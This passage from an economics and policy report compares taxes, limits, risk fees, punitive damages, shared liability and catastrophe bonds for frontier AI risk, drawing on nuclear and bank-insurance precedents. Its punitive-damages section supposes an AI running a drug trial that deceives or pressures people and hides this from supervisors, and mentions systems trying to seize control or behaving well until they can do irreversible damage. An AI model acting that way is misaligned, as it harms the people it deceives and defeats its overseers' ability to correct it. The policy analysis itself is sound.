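Now suppose the system is harmless up to a scale of 100 and causes a $1 trillion disaster beyond it. With the same tax, the developer has a 50% chance of going to 120 and causing the disaster. A tax of $120 million would prevent this, but if the system is less valuable than expected, the developer stops at 60 and society loses $4 billion of harmless benefits. A limit of 100 prevents the disaster at no cost. Weitzman gave the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price for flights would be more efficient in theory, but too few planes might turn up.

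AI risk may well have thresholds like this. A small improvement in a model's knowledge of biology could turn a failed attack into a successful one. But nobody knows where the thresholds are, so expected harm rises more smoothly. If the threshold for a $10 billion disaster is equally likely to be at any scale from 50 to 150, each unit in that range adds one percentage point to the disaster's probability and $100 million to the expected harm, so a tax of $100 million per unit is ideal again. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, each unit adds $10 billion, far more than the unit is worth to the developer. The developer should then stop at 50, and a limit is the better way to ensure this.

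The formula leaves out the government's uncertainty about the harm, because that uncertainty usually makes taxes and limits worse by the same amount. Weitzman noted an exception that probably applies to AI. The most capable systems are likely to be both the most profitable and the most dangerous. This favours a limit over a tax, because developers would be most willing to pay the tax and carry on when holding back mattered most.

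A tax leads companies that can cut back cheaply to cut back more than others, which is useful when there are many companies with different costs. This advantage is probably small for the most advanced AI systems, because only a few companies build them and those companies use similar methods.

However, Weitzman compared limits only with taxes that charge the same for every unit. He admitted that he had no good theoretical reason to ignore a charge that follows the whole schedule of expected harm, and said he considered only the two simple policies because they are familiar and easy to understand. *Prices vs. Quantities* (2026), a newer paper with the same title as Weitzman's, mentions that Kaplow and Shavell criticised this restriction in 2002. For example, a charge that is zero up to a scale of 100 and $1 trillion beyond it would stop the developer as surely as a limit. Weitzman's argument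 therefore counts much more against a flat tax on computing power than against a risk-based fee.

But a risk-based fee is harder to run. Weitzman observed that prices are at a disadvantage when something is hard to measure on a continuous scale but easy to check against a pass-or-fail test. A regulator may be able to tell that a model gives useful help with making pathogens long before it can tell whether the risk is 0.1% or 0.2%.

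### Limits for a cautious regulator

Recent theoretical work favours limits for regulators who want to guard against the worst case. *Prices vs. Quantities* (2026) finds that this holds even when every step of restraint brings the same benefit, the case in which Weitzman would use a tax.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) considers a regulator that does not know what a developer will learn as it builds a new technology. The policy with the best worst-case result is to leave development untaxed up to a fixed limit and prohibit it beyond that. An untaxed developer can respond fully to what it learns, including bad news. The limit protects society from a developer that goes much too far because it keeps finding slightly encouraging evidence.

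A later model in *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) assumes that a developer cannot reverse an increase in scale, and that people learn about the danger both by using the technology and by waiting. Under these assumptions, the best policy is a cap on how fast the technology can grow, which the regulator updates as evidence comes in. Unlike other policies with the same guarantee, this cap would never give the regulator a reason to abandon it later.

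These results depend on how cautious the regulator is. A regulator that cares about the average outcome could still prefer a charge. The argument against taxing below the limit also assumes that the developer will slow down if it finds evidence of danger. A developer that would lose little in a disaster has less reason to slow down, and a charge would give it more.

A government could also cap the risk itself. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested a cap of 1% a month on the existential risk each leading company may create, as judged by outside assessors. Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, tested a similar cap in a model based on the group's judgments. Without new safety research, the most advanced system in his model would be about 57 times over the cap. Even if the developer used all of its computing power for safety research, it would need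 at least 17 months to comply. If that research were half as productive as he assumes, it would need about 34 months, which is longer than the 30 he allows before a rival might catch up.

Gan concludes that a cap on risk leaves the length of the delay uncertain, while a rule that fixes how developers divide their computing power leaves the risk uncertain. A charge on risk would leave both uncertain, because the developer would decide how much delay to avoid by paying the charge. That is a serious weakness if some level of risk is unacceptable at any price. But a cap on risk is no easier to run than a charge on risk, since both require someone to estimate the risk.

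### Can a tax buy time?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might cause a disaster. In the model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, so society should adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage.

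In their example, the new technology has a 20% chance of eventually causing a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would then be unable to stop using it, and the yearly damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years, because a more powerful technology does more damage in a disaster.

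Companies adopt too early because they ignore part of the damage. The tax that corrects this is

yearly tax = chance of a disaster that year × chance of being stuck × long-run damage to others

In one example, a disaster would cost society four times the sector's output every year, and the sector's companies would bear half of that cost. In the first year, the chance of a disaster is 1% and the chance of being stuck is 50%. With the slower-growing technology, the long-run damage to others is worth about 143 years of the sector's output, so the tax is about 71% of output. After 40 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming has fallen to about 3%, and the tax to about 12% of output.

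A government would need a different rate for each sector, because a single rate delays adoption most in the sectors where companies themselves have the most to lose, and these may not be the most dangerous for everyone else. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of social media disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. A temporary ban on the most dangerous uses can correct this, and combining the ban with a tax works better than either alone.

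The long delays depend on Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that evidence arrives at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that if people learn about harm mainly by using AI, faster adoption is generally better, especially if they can reverse it. His argument is good for dangers that first appear as small accidents, but poor for a disaster that comes without warning and that nobody can undo.

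People may also learn less from waiting than the model assumes, because AI systems keep changing. Twenty safe years with weak systems would provide little evidence about the first system capable of escaping human control, and a tax that had fallen steadily during those years would be at its lowest when that system arrived.

### Using charges and licences together

A licensed developer has no financial reason to be safer than its licence requires, except to protect what it could lose itself. The developer in the earlier example has $100 billion in assets and could cause a $10 trillion disaster. If the licence allows a risk of up to 0.1%, the developer spends $4.6 billion on care to qualify and then stops, leaving about $10 billion of expected harm. The correct charge would lead it to spend $7.8 billion, as before, and cut the total cost to society from $14.6 billion to $9.8 billion. A stricter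 licence could achieve the same result, but only if the regulator knew what it would cost this developer to remove the remaining risk.

A licence can make up for a charge that is too low if it does not rely on the same mistaken estimate. If the government underestimates the danger tenfold, the charge leads the developer to spend only $3.4 billion on precautions. A licence requiring a risk below 0.1% would not help, because the regulator would wrongly conclude that the developer had met the standard. But a licence requiring specific precautions that cost $4.6 billion would still make the developer take them.

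Charges also raise money, which could pay for the testing that licences require. A limit raises none unless the government sells permits. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose tradable permits for AI computation to save energy and help smaller companies. Many carbon-trading schemes give permits away, but a government could auction them. If permits covered computing power, a careless developer could buy them from a careful one and increase the danger without increasing the total computing power used. Permits meant to limit catastrophic risk would have to be based on each developer's risk instead.

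Bornstein and Bedi also mention a deposit that a developer would get back with interest if its model caused no safety problems for a set time. The deposit would ensure that some money was available after an accident. But a developer that is sure its model is safe expects to get the deposit back, so the deposit would deter that developer no more than damages of the same size would.

Developers and regulators can also disagree about which precautions work. A risk-based fee rewards the precautions that the regulator believes in, so a developer that knows of a better one saves nothing on the fee until it convinces the regulator. The threat of damages encourages a developer to do whatever it thinks will prevent harm, which is a good reason to keep liability for losses that it can pay. In an early version of their paper, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2023) found that neither approval nor liability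 was enough alone. Combining compulsory testing with liability gave the best result, even when developers could not pay for all of the harm, provided that testing cost little. Testing would not meet that condition if it could itself cause the catastrophe.

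## Could courts, shared liability or bond markets do the same job?

Developers could pay for catastrophic risk without a government setting the price. Courts could make them pay for it after a smaller accident, rivals could cover one another's liabilities, or investors could sell them protection through the bond market. Under each arrangement, someone still has to judge the danger, and a large enough disaster would exceed the money available.

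### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts normally award compensatory damages, which make up for the harm a victim has suffered. Punitive damages are added on top. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes using them to charge developers for the risk of disasters that didn't happen. If an AI system does a little harm in a way that shows it could have done far more, the developer would pay for both the harm and the risk of the larger disaster.

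*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug harms 100 people, who each lose $100,000, so compensatory damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that releasing the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. The court divides the $2 billion among the victims, who each receive $20 million on top of their $100,000.

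Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a general formula for each victim's punitive award, S:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. CP is the victim's compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm the developer should have expected from the system. EP measures how closely the victim's injury is related to the larger danger. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of disaster, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. EA is the average of this measure over all injuries.

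Suppose the system's deception and its arithmetic mistakes each cause $5 million of injuries, and EP is 1 for the deception and 0.2 for the arithmetic mistakes. If N is $2 billion, victims of the deception would share about $1.7 billion in punitive damages, and victims of the arithmetic mistakes would share about $330 million. The developer would therefore have more reason to prevent deception than arithmetic mistakes.

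The $2 billion award in the clinical trial example is the right size only if the accident was certain to happen. If it had a 10% chance of happening, a $2 billion award would cost the developer $200 million on average, a tenth of the expected harm. The formula can correct for this because CT, the compensable harm the developer should have expected, would then be only $1 million. Each victim's award would rise tenfold, bringing the total to $20 billion and the developer's average payment back to $2 billion. But Weil suggests that courts could estimate CT by adding up the harm the system has actually done. This would undercharge any developer whose system was unlikely to cause a warning accident.

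### Would developers suppress the warnings?

A developer could try to avoid punitive damages by preventing small accidents while leaving the large risk alone. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil said this possibility worried him, but he argued that the formula removes most of the reward. If a developer makes small accidents half as likely, CT halves and the punitive award in each remaining case doubles. The developer expects to pay less in compensatory damages, but its expected punitive damages stay the same unless it reduces N or eliminates the small accidents altogether.

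This answer works as long as the developer can pay the larger awards. In the clinical trial example, a developer with $100 billion would save nothing on punitive damages by reducing the chance of an accident from 10% to 2%, because the award would rise from $20 billion to $100 billion. At a 1% chance, the award should be $200 billion, but the developer can lose only $100 billion, so its expected payment falls from $2 billion to $1 billion. If courts used the shortcut, suppression would save the developer money much sooner, because the award would stay at $2 billion. Cutting the chance of an accident from 10% to 1% would then reduce the expected payment from $200 million to $20 million.

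The developer's ability to pay also limits how large a disaster the courts can charge for. Weil calculates that if developers expect 1,000 warning accidents for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. In the interview he put the largest available policies at around $10 billion, so expecting 1,000 warning accidents would be enough for a $10 trillion disaster, while expecting ten would be enough for only a $100 billion disaster. If extinction counts as an $80 quadrillion loss, even a developer that could pay $100 billion would need to expect 800,000 warning accidents for every extinction for punitive damages to account for the full loss.

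For a developer with given assets, an upfront charge can cover larger risks than punitive damages can. A developer with $100 billion in assets can afford the $10 billion charge for a 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster. But if there is only a 5% chance of a warning accident, punitive damages would have to be $200 billion to have the same effect, more than the developer could pay. The two methods can cover equally large risks only when a warning accident is certain.

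Weil points out that his plan needs few accidents, and perhaps none, because developers respond to the awards they expect. But it works only if they think warnings are likely. He suggests that a system might reveal itself by trying and failing to take control, or by pursuing a narrow goal that doesn't require it to stay undetected afterwards. Another system might behave well until it could do irreversible damage. Weil accepts that governments may need other policies, such as approval before release, for dangers that give little warning.

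### Trout's objections

Trout made four objections to punitive damages when he proposed his own indemnity programme in 2024. Weil has addressed much the same points, mostly in reply to other critics.

Trout objects on legal grounds that nobody has used punitive damages in this way before. He thinks the plan might violate the American constitution's due process guarantee and would require a major change to the whole of accident law. Weil agrees that the barriers are formidable. American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to set them at a large multiple of the compensation, such as the multiple of 200 in the clinical trial example.

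Weil also told AXRP that courts were unlikely to make the change unprompted. Shavell and Polinsky had argued long before that punitive damages should make up for cases in which an injurer escapes payment, and courts did not follow their advice. Weil therefore wants legislation, which could remove the requirement of malice and give companies fair notice of what they might owe. But an upfront charge also needs legislation, so his plan loses much of its practical advantage over one.

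Trout also doubts that courts could find many small accidents related to the uninsurable risks. Weil concedes that his plan works badly if such accidents are unlikely, but he sees no strong reason to think they are. Neither side has much evidence, since nobody knows how often a dangerous system would cause a small accident before a catastrophic one.

Trout's third objection is that courts would estimate the risk erratically and ignore much of the available information. Weil replies that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of it, and that a jury would know more than a regulator because it would have seen how the system failed. He also thinks that large jury errors would do little damage if they were not biased in one direction, because a developer deciding whether to take a risk cares about the average award.

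However, jury errors don't cancel out when a developer can't pay the larger awards. Suppose the correct award is $80 billion and juries are equally likely to choose $20 billion or $140 billion. The average award is still $80 billion, but a developer with $100 billion would expect to pay only $60 billion.

The jury's extra knowledge is also of limited use, because Weil wants the award to reflect what a reasonable developer would have thought when it trained or released the system. Expert evaluators could use the accident to decide which routes to disaster to study, but they should not raise their probability estimates because it happened. Jurors who have just heard how an AI system deceived 100 patients may find it hard not to raise theirs.

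Finally, Trout argues that punitive damages would be an unreliable guide to what developers should fix, and that developers might consider it safer to spend money on lawyers than on preventing harm. Weil's best answer is to make insurance compulsory. A regulator would decide how much harm a system might do, and the developer could not release it without cover for that amount. The developer would pay a premium from the day of release, and a cautious insurer could restrain a developer that thought its system was safe.

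An insurer would set this premium and charge it upfront, so it would also meet the earlier objection that optimistic developers ignore the threat of damages. But it would work only for losses that insurers could pay. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers, and that much larger ones are almost uninsurable. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, add that a fault in one widely used model could produce claims from many customers at once, so insurers could not rely on most customers having few losses in a given year. Requiring a developer to insure against a $1 trillion loss would therefore amount to a ban, unless its investors provided the money.

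Weil is not against corrective taxes and used to campaign for one on carbon. He told AXRP that AI is different because every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage, while two AI models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. That objection applies to a flat tax on computing power but not to a fee based on each system's risk. Weil doubts that anyone can assess a system's risk well enough before release to set such a fee, and says a government able to do so might permit or forbid the system instead. But permission alone would not reward a developer for reducing the risk that remains.

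### Making rivals share the bill

A developer has little financial reason to worry about damage done by a rival's system. To change this, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if one of the leading developers causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the others must cover the rest. Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, based the idea on American guaranty associations, through which insurers help pay the claims of an insurer that fails. Nuclear operators have a similar arrangement.

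Suppose there are five developers worth $100 billion each, and one causes a $300 billion disaster. It pays its $100 billion, and the other four cover the remaining $200 billion, an average of $50 billion each, with riskier companies paying more. Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from measures such as computing power, the number of parameters in a company's models and its revenue from AI. These are easy to observe, but none of them falls when a developer takes better precautions, so the formula would need to include safety practices.

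Shared liability would give each developer a reason to watch the others. Friedman expects them to share safety tools, agree on outside audits and perhaps set up a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done. He argues that developers can act faster than regulators, and he would consider exempting their safety agreements from competition law. A mutual insurer could collect premiums before any harm occurred, so part of the liability would become an upfront charge.

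Shared liability doesn't increase what the responsible company can lose. Even if four equally rich rivals were liable for damages it couldn't pay, the developer in the earlier worked example would still lose at most $100 billion and spend nothing on care. If the rivals could make it act in the group's interest, it would spend about $1.8 billion and reduce the risk from 1% to 0.4%. Under the correct upfront charge, it would spend $7.8 billion.

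Even the smaller improvement depends on how much influence the rivals have. They could offer a careless company help or refuse to cooperate with it, but companies in a race have good reasons to hide their most advanced work. Friedman thinks shared liability would slow the race, because each company would bear part of the cost if another was careless. It might, but a company that expects to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by winning could still accept that cost.

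The plan also fails when the whole industry can't pay for the damage. Friedman cites an estimate that the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A loss of that size would bankrupt all five developers in the example and leave about 97% of the damage unpaid. Each developer would lose everything regardless of its share of the liability, so safer companies would no longer benefit from having a smaller share. A disaster caused by AI would probably also reduce the value of AI companies just when they had to pay.

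Friedman would normally make rivals pay only after the responsible company had used up its own money, because otherwise it could take risks at their expense. But he worries that this could bankrupt a company close to an important advance in safety. He suggests that rivals could start paying earlier in such cases, perhaps through loans the company would have to repay. A large enough disaster would make this problem worse by bankrupting every leading developer, including the careful ones.

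Shared liability also depends on a court finding someone liable. If victims had to prove negligence and usually failed, rivals would rarely owe anything. Friedman's plan therefore works better with strict liability, which would also strengthen the threat of punitive damages.

### Selling the risk to investors

Catastrophe bonds bring in money from outside the industry. Insurers use them to protect themselves against disasters such as hurricanes and earthquakes. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes that AI developers do the same. Daniel Reti runs Exona Lab, a startup that works on measuring AI risk, so he could benefit from such a market.

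Investors would put their money into a separate company created for the bond, which would keep it in safe assets. The developer would pay them a coupon, a regular payment much like an insurance premium. If a disaster of the kind defined in the bond occurred before it expired, some or all of the money would go towards the damage. Otherwise, the investors would get their money back. The payout would not depend on the developer's solvency, because investors would have handed over the money in advance.

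Reti and Weil assume that investors in the bonds would expect to lose 2% of their money a year. Because that figure is so uncertain, they would demand a premium of four to six times the expected loss on top of it, which brings the coupon to 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support bonds worth roughly $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil think that wider participation and legal requirements could raise the bonds' value to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

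Existing bonds suggest that investors will accept some risks of this kind. Artemis, a news service that covers the catastrophe bond market, reports that the insurer AXA XL used a 2026 bond to cover itself against losses from terrorism in the United States. The $67.5 million bond had an expected loss of 2.16% and paid investors 6% for taking the risk, a much smaller mark-up than Reti and Weil expect for AI. But AXA XL had a specialised model of terrorism risk, and Carpenter and colleagues doubt that bond markets can work for AI without comparable data on losses. The whole market is also too small to cover the largest possible disasters. Artemis put it at $67.6 billion in late November 2026, less than 1% of the cost of a $10 trillion disaster.

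### A charge priced by investors

To encourage safety, Reti and Weil would tie each developer's coupon to a Catastrophic Risk Index. Independent assessors would examine each developer's safety practices and test its models, and developers with worse results would pay a higher surcharge. The index would work like a credit rating, which affects how much a company pays to borrow.

A law could require developers to have such a bond before they receive a licence. The coupon would then be an upfront charge, because the developer would have to pay it before any harm occurred. Developers could reduce the charge by becoming safer. Investors would set the general price, and the assessors would decide how much each developer saved.

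Safer developers would save little at first. If the safest developer paid 10% on a $100 million bond and the most dangerous paid 14%, the safest would save $4 million a year. Reti and Weil say that leading developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance, so this saving would hardly change their plans.

A larger problem is that investors care only about losing what they put in. Suppose a developer has a $500 million bond and a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 trillion disaster. Investors expect to lose $5 million a year. With Reti and Weil's mark-up, the coupon would be $25 million to $35 million a year, while the expected harm is $100 billion. Halving the risk would save the developer around $15 million and spare the public $50 billion of expected harm. If the possible disaster were ten times larger but no more likely, the coupon would stay the same.

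The bond must also define a catastrophe precisely. It could pay out after a court awards damages, which would be accurate but slow. Paying out after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would be faster, but it is hard to choose an event that reliably indicates a disaster. The bond could also pay out when AI-related losses across the industry pass a certain level. This avoids disputes about which company was responsible but weakens each company's reason to be careful. Reti and Weil suggest setting the money aside after a technical failure and releasing it once a court confirms liability.

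Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026) propose in *AI Risk Bonds* that each developer define the events that would make investors lose their money. They expect investors to demand higher returns if the definition is vague or too narrow. Investors might well demand more for a vague definition, but a narrow one makes them less likely to lose their money, so they should accept a lower return. Developers could then save money by choosing events that almost never happen. A government that made bonds compulsory would need to set the definition itself, or at least a minimum standard.

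However the bond defines a catastrophe, investors would not charge for the risk of extinction. They will want a higher return from an AI bond than from government debt if a blackout could wipe out only the AI bond. Extinction would make both investments worthless and leave nobody to spend the money, so it gives investors no reason to prefer government debt. The coupon would therefore be the same whether the risk of extinction was zero or 1%. A collapse that destroyed the courts and financial markets would cause much the same problem, since nobody could confirm the event or distribute the money.

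Reti and Weil argue that the bonds would still make extinction less likely by encouraging better safety practices. This could happen if the same precautions prevent both large and small disasters, or if the assessors count extinction risk in the index. In the second case, the assessors would have to estimate that risk themselves, much as a government would to set an upfront charge.

Reti and Weil also argue that if investors refused to buy the bonds at plausible prices, this would suggest that AI is more dangerous than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors could equally refuse because they distrust the bonds' definition of a catastrophe, or because the bonds are likely to lose money at the same time as their technology shares. Reti and Weil note that investors could offset the risk of simultaneous losses by betting against technology shares, but that would make the bonds more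 expensive to hold.

The table compares these arrangements with a charge set by the state.

| Arrangement | When the developer pays | Who estimates the risk | Largest loss it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-set charge | Before any harm | A government agency or the experts it surveys | Any size, if the developer can afford the expected harm |
| Punitive damages | After a smaller accident | A jury, with expert witnesses | The most a developer can pay, multiplied by the expected number of warnings per catastrophe |
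| Shared liability | After the catastrophe, or earlier through a mutual | A formula sets the shares, and a mutual could set premiums | The combined wealth of the leading developers |
| Catastrophe bonds | Regularly, before any harm | Investors and independent assessors | The size of the bonds, at first up to about $500 million in total |

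## What have upfront charges done in other dangerous industries?

For decades, governments have charged nuclear plants, banks and oil companies for the risk of disaster. The best evidence that such a charge can change behaviour comes from American banks, which were more likely to become safer when doing so cut their insurance premiums by more. Most of the other charges depend on size or volume, so a company that takes more care pays the same. For research on dangerous pathogens, where one accident could kill millions, such a charge has only been proposed.

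### Nuclear power: a fee on capacity

In the 1950s, American utilities faced possible losses from nuclear accidents far beyond what insurers could cover. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited liability to $560 million per accident. Operators had to buy private insurance, and the government promised to pay up to $500 million of any damages above it. In return, operators paid the kind of indemnity fee that Trout would adapt for AI. The full rate was $30 a year for every 1,000 kilowatts of heat that a reactor could produce, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

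At that rate, the operator of a 3-million-kilowatt reactor would have paid $90,000 a year for $500 million of cover. That price would be fair if the government expected to pay out the full amount about once every 5,600 years of operation. The fee may therefore have been high enough on average, but it did not vary with how well the operator ran the plant.

Capacity is also a poor guide to danger. Arceneaux and colleagues collected estimates of the worst accident at several plants from the owners' licence renewal applications. At Indian Point 2, near New York City, the worst accident would do about $42 billion of economic damage outside the plant and had a chance of about one in 1.5 million a year, so its expected cost was about $27,000 a year. At Nine Mile Point 2, in a rural area on Lake Ontario, the damage would be $11 billion, but the accident was ten times as likely, so the expected cost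 was about $74,000 a year. Because the two reactors have similar capacities, their fees at the full rate would have differed by only 8%.

In 1975, Congress began to replace the government's promise by requiring operators to pay for one another's accidents. Federal regulations (eCFR, as of August 2026) require $500 million of private insurance for each site with a large reactor. If the damage exceeds that, the reactor owners share the rest equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* counts 95 reactors in the scheme, which together could raise about $15 billion. With a 5% surcharge and the private insurance, the total would be about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Congress would have to decide whether to pay for any damage beyond that.

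Owners pay into the shared pool only after an accident. If an accident caused $10 billion in damage, private insurance would cover $500 million and owners would owe $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. The owner of the reactor that caused the accident would owe 1% of the damage for it, the same as for a reactor with a perfect record. Owners need not pay more than $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting the money would take more than four years.

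Operators of large reactors still owe an indemnity fee, although the government no longer indemnifies them. The minimum is $100 a year, and the NRC spends about $45 to collect it.

The private insurance does reward safer operation a little. American Nuclear Insurers, the group of companies that sells it, compares each reactor's history of radiation releases and regulatory problems with other reactors' records and adjusts the premium. But a reactor's size and location usually affect the premium more. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, so a 20% discount for a good record would save its owner only $220,000 a year. The insurers also hold back about three-quarters of each premium for ten years, then refund part of it if the whole industry has had few claims. An owner that takes more care shares the benefit of this refund with all the others.

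No American nuclear accident has used up the first layer of insurance. The most expensive, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million. This record is weak evidence for the fees, because the NRC also licenses and inspects the plants. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) gives much of the credit to inspections by insurers and to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's self-policing body. The institute once got a utility's two top executives dismissed by telling its board and the NRC about warnings the company had ignored. AI developers could set up a similar body whether or not a government charged them for risk.

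Critics call the limit on liability a subsidy because it spares operators the cost of the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion.

Trout nevertheless recommends a limit for AI developers, combined with compulsory insurance. He expects that a limit much above $200 billion would make them do less work on AI without making them more careful. Whether he is right depends on how well precautions work. In the earlier worked example, where precautions work very well, a developer that could lose $200 billion would spend nothing on them, while one that had to pay for the full $10 trillion of harm would spend $7.8 billion.

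### Deposit insurance: from flat rates to risk-based premiums

US banks insure their customers' deposits with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency. From 1934 until 1993, every bank paid the same rate, so a careful bank helped pay for the risks its rivals took. Hundreds of banks failed in the 1980s and early 1990s, and Congress ordered the FDIC to charge riskier banks more.

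The FDIC sorted banks into nine groups, using three levels of capital and three levels of concern among bank examiners. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or the insurer lose anything. *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020) reports the premium rates and how often banks in each group failed within five years. The table shows three of the groups, with premiums in cents per $100 of deposits.

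| Bank's condition | Premium, 1993–95 | Premium, 1996–2006 | Premium, 2007–08 | Failed within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised, healthy | 23 | 0 | 5 to 7 | 0.8% |
| Adequately capitalised, some concern | 29 | 10 | 10 | 5.5% |
| Undercapitalised, serious concern | 31 | 27 | 43 | 28.8% |

The weakest banks were 37 times as likely to fail as the strongest, but at first their premiums were only a third higher. The FDIC kept the range narrow because it needed a lot of money to refill its fund, most banks were in the safest group, and it feared that charging weak banks the full price would make them fail. An AI regulator would face the same problem with a dangerous developer that is short of money. But a bank's failure costs its insurer money, whereas the failure of a reckless AI company might make everyone safer, as long as someone took proper charge of its models.

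The system then almost stopped working for a decade. Congress had set the fund's target at 1.25% of insured deposits, and a 1996 law barred the FDIC from charging healthy, well-capitalised banks while the fund was at or above that target. More than 95% of banks paid nothing from then until the end of 2006. Over 1,100 new banks, with $262 billion in deposits, had never paid a premium. The FDIC complained in an options paper that most banks paid nothing when they were doing well and high premiums when banks were failing. Congress lifted the ban in 2006, shortly before the next financial crisis.

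The mistake was to treat the premium as a way to fill a fund. A full fund doesn't make a risky bank safer, and a bank that pays no premium has no reason to think about the risk it creates. An AI charge could fail the same way if developers stopped paying once a disaster fund reached its target.

### Did the premiums make banks safer?

For 18 months in the mid-1990s, similar banks paid very different premiums because one of the FDIC's two insurance funds happened to reach its target before the other. One fund mainly covered banks, and the other mainly covered savings institutions, which specialise in home loans. When the bank fund reached its target in 1995, the FDIC cut its members' premiums. The safest banks in that fund then paid 4 cents per $100 and the riskiest paid 31 cents, a difference of 27 cents. In the savings fund, rates still ran from 23 to 31 cents, a difference of 8 cents.

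In *Insurance Pricing, Distortions, and Moral Hazard*, Shoukry (2024) used this gap to test whether premiums affect risk. Risky institutions in the bank fund, which could save more by becoming safer, were more likely to move to a safer group than risky institutions in the savings fund. Safe institutions in the bank fund were also more likely to stay safe. There was little sign of either difference in most periods when the two funds charged the same rates. Some institutions began to improve just before the cut, probably because they expected it and might have to wait a year for their next examination.

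This is the strongest evidence that a risk-based charge can work, though Shoukry measured movements between premium groups, not actual failures. An institution could move to a better group by increasing its capital or earning a better rating from examiners, and institutions with more capital and better ratings had failed less often. A developer that scored better on an AI safety test would not necessarily be less likely to cause a catastrophe, and there is no record of catastrophes to check the test against.

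The high premiums also had side effects. Savings institutions replaced some of their deposits with loans from the Federal Home Loan Banks, on which they paid no premium. They held less cash and lent more, apparently to earn back the premiums. Institutions with deposits in both funds found a loophole in the rules for selling deposits. In 1995, Home Savings of America sold more than $8 billion of deposits to another bank. The seller's deposits in the expensive fund fell by about $7 billion, but the buyer's rose by only about $3 billion, so about $4 billion seems to have moved to the cheaper fund.

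These results fit the theory that how much care a payer takes depends on how steeply its charge falls as it becomes safer. Institutions reduced their risk when doing so saved them more money, but a higher bill alone pushed them towards other kinds of funding and riskier uses of their money. AI developers would also look for ways to avoid a charge. If a government charged only for training runs above a certain size, a developer could train a smaller model and then run it with more computing power each time someone used it.

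### Charging banks for a crisis

The European Union also charged banks in advance, through a Single Resolution Fund that helps to wind up failing banks, mostly in the euro area. Banks contributed every year from 2016 to 2023. Regulators based a large bank's contribution on its size, measured as its liabilities minus its own capital and insured deposits. They then multiplied this by between 0.8 and 1.5, depending on the bank's capital, sources of funding and links to other banks. The riskiest bank therefore paid less than twice as much as the safest bank of the same size, a narrow range compared with the failure rates that the FDIC found. Regular contributions stopped in 2024, after the fund reached its target of 1% of insured deposits, with about €78 billion. Risky banks then had no regular charge to reduce by becoming safer, like most American banks between 1996 and 2006.

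Neither scheme charges a bank in full for the damage that a financial crisis does to everyone else. Viral Acharya, Lasse Pedersen, Thomas Philippon and Matthew Richardson proposed a tax that would, in *Measuring Systemic Risk* (2017). Each bank would pay for two things:

tax = expected cost of guaranteeing its debts + expected cost of a crisis × its share of the blame

A bank's share of the charge depends on how much capital it would lack when the whole banking system was short of capital. Suppose a crisis has a 2% chance each year and would cost the economy $1 trillion. The expected cost is $20 billion a year, so a bank responsible for 5% of the shortfall would pay $1 billion a year. A bank just as likely to fail, but usually when healthy rivals could buy it, would pay much less.

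Acharya and his co-authors estimated these shares from how each bank's stock price moved on the stock market's worst 5% of days. This measure, together with how much a bank had borrowed, helped predict which banks would lose the most in the crisis of 2007 to 2009. Governments made the most important banks hold more capital instead of adopting the tax.

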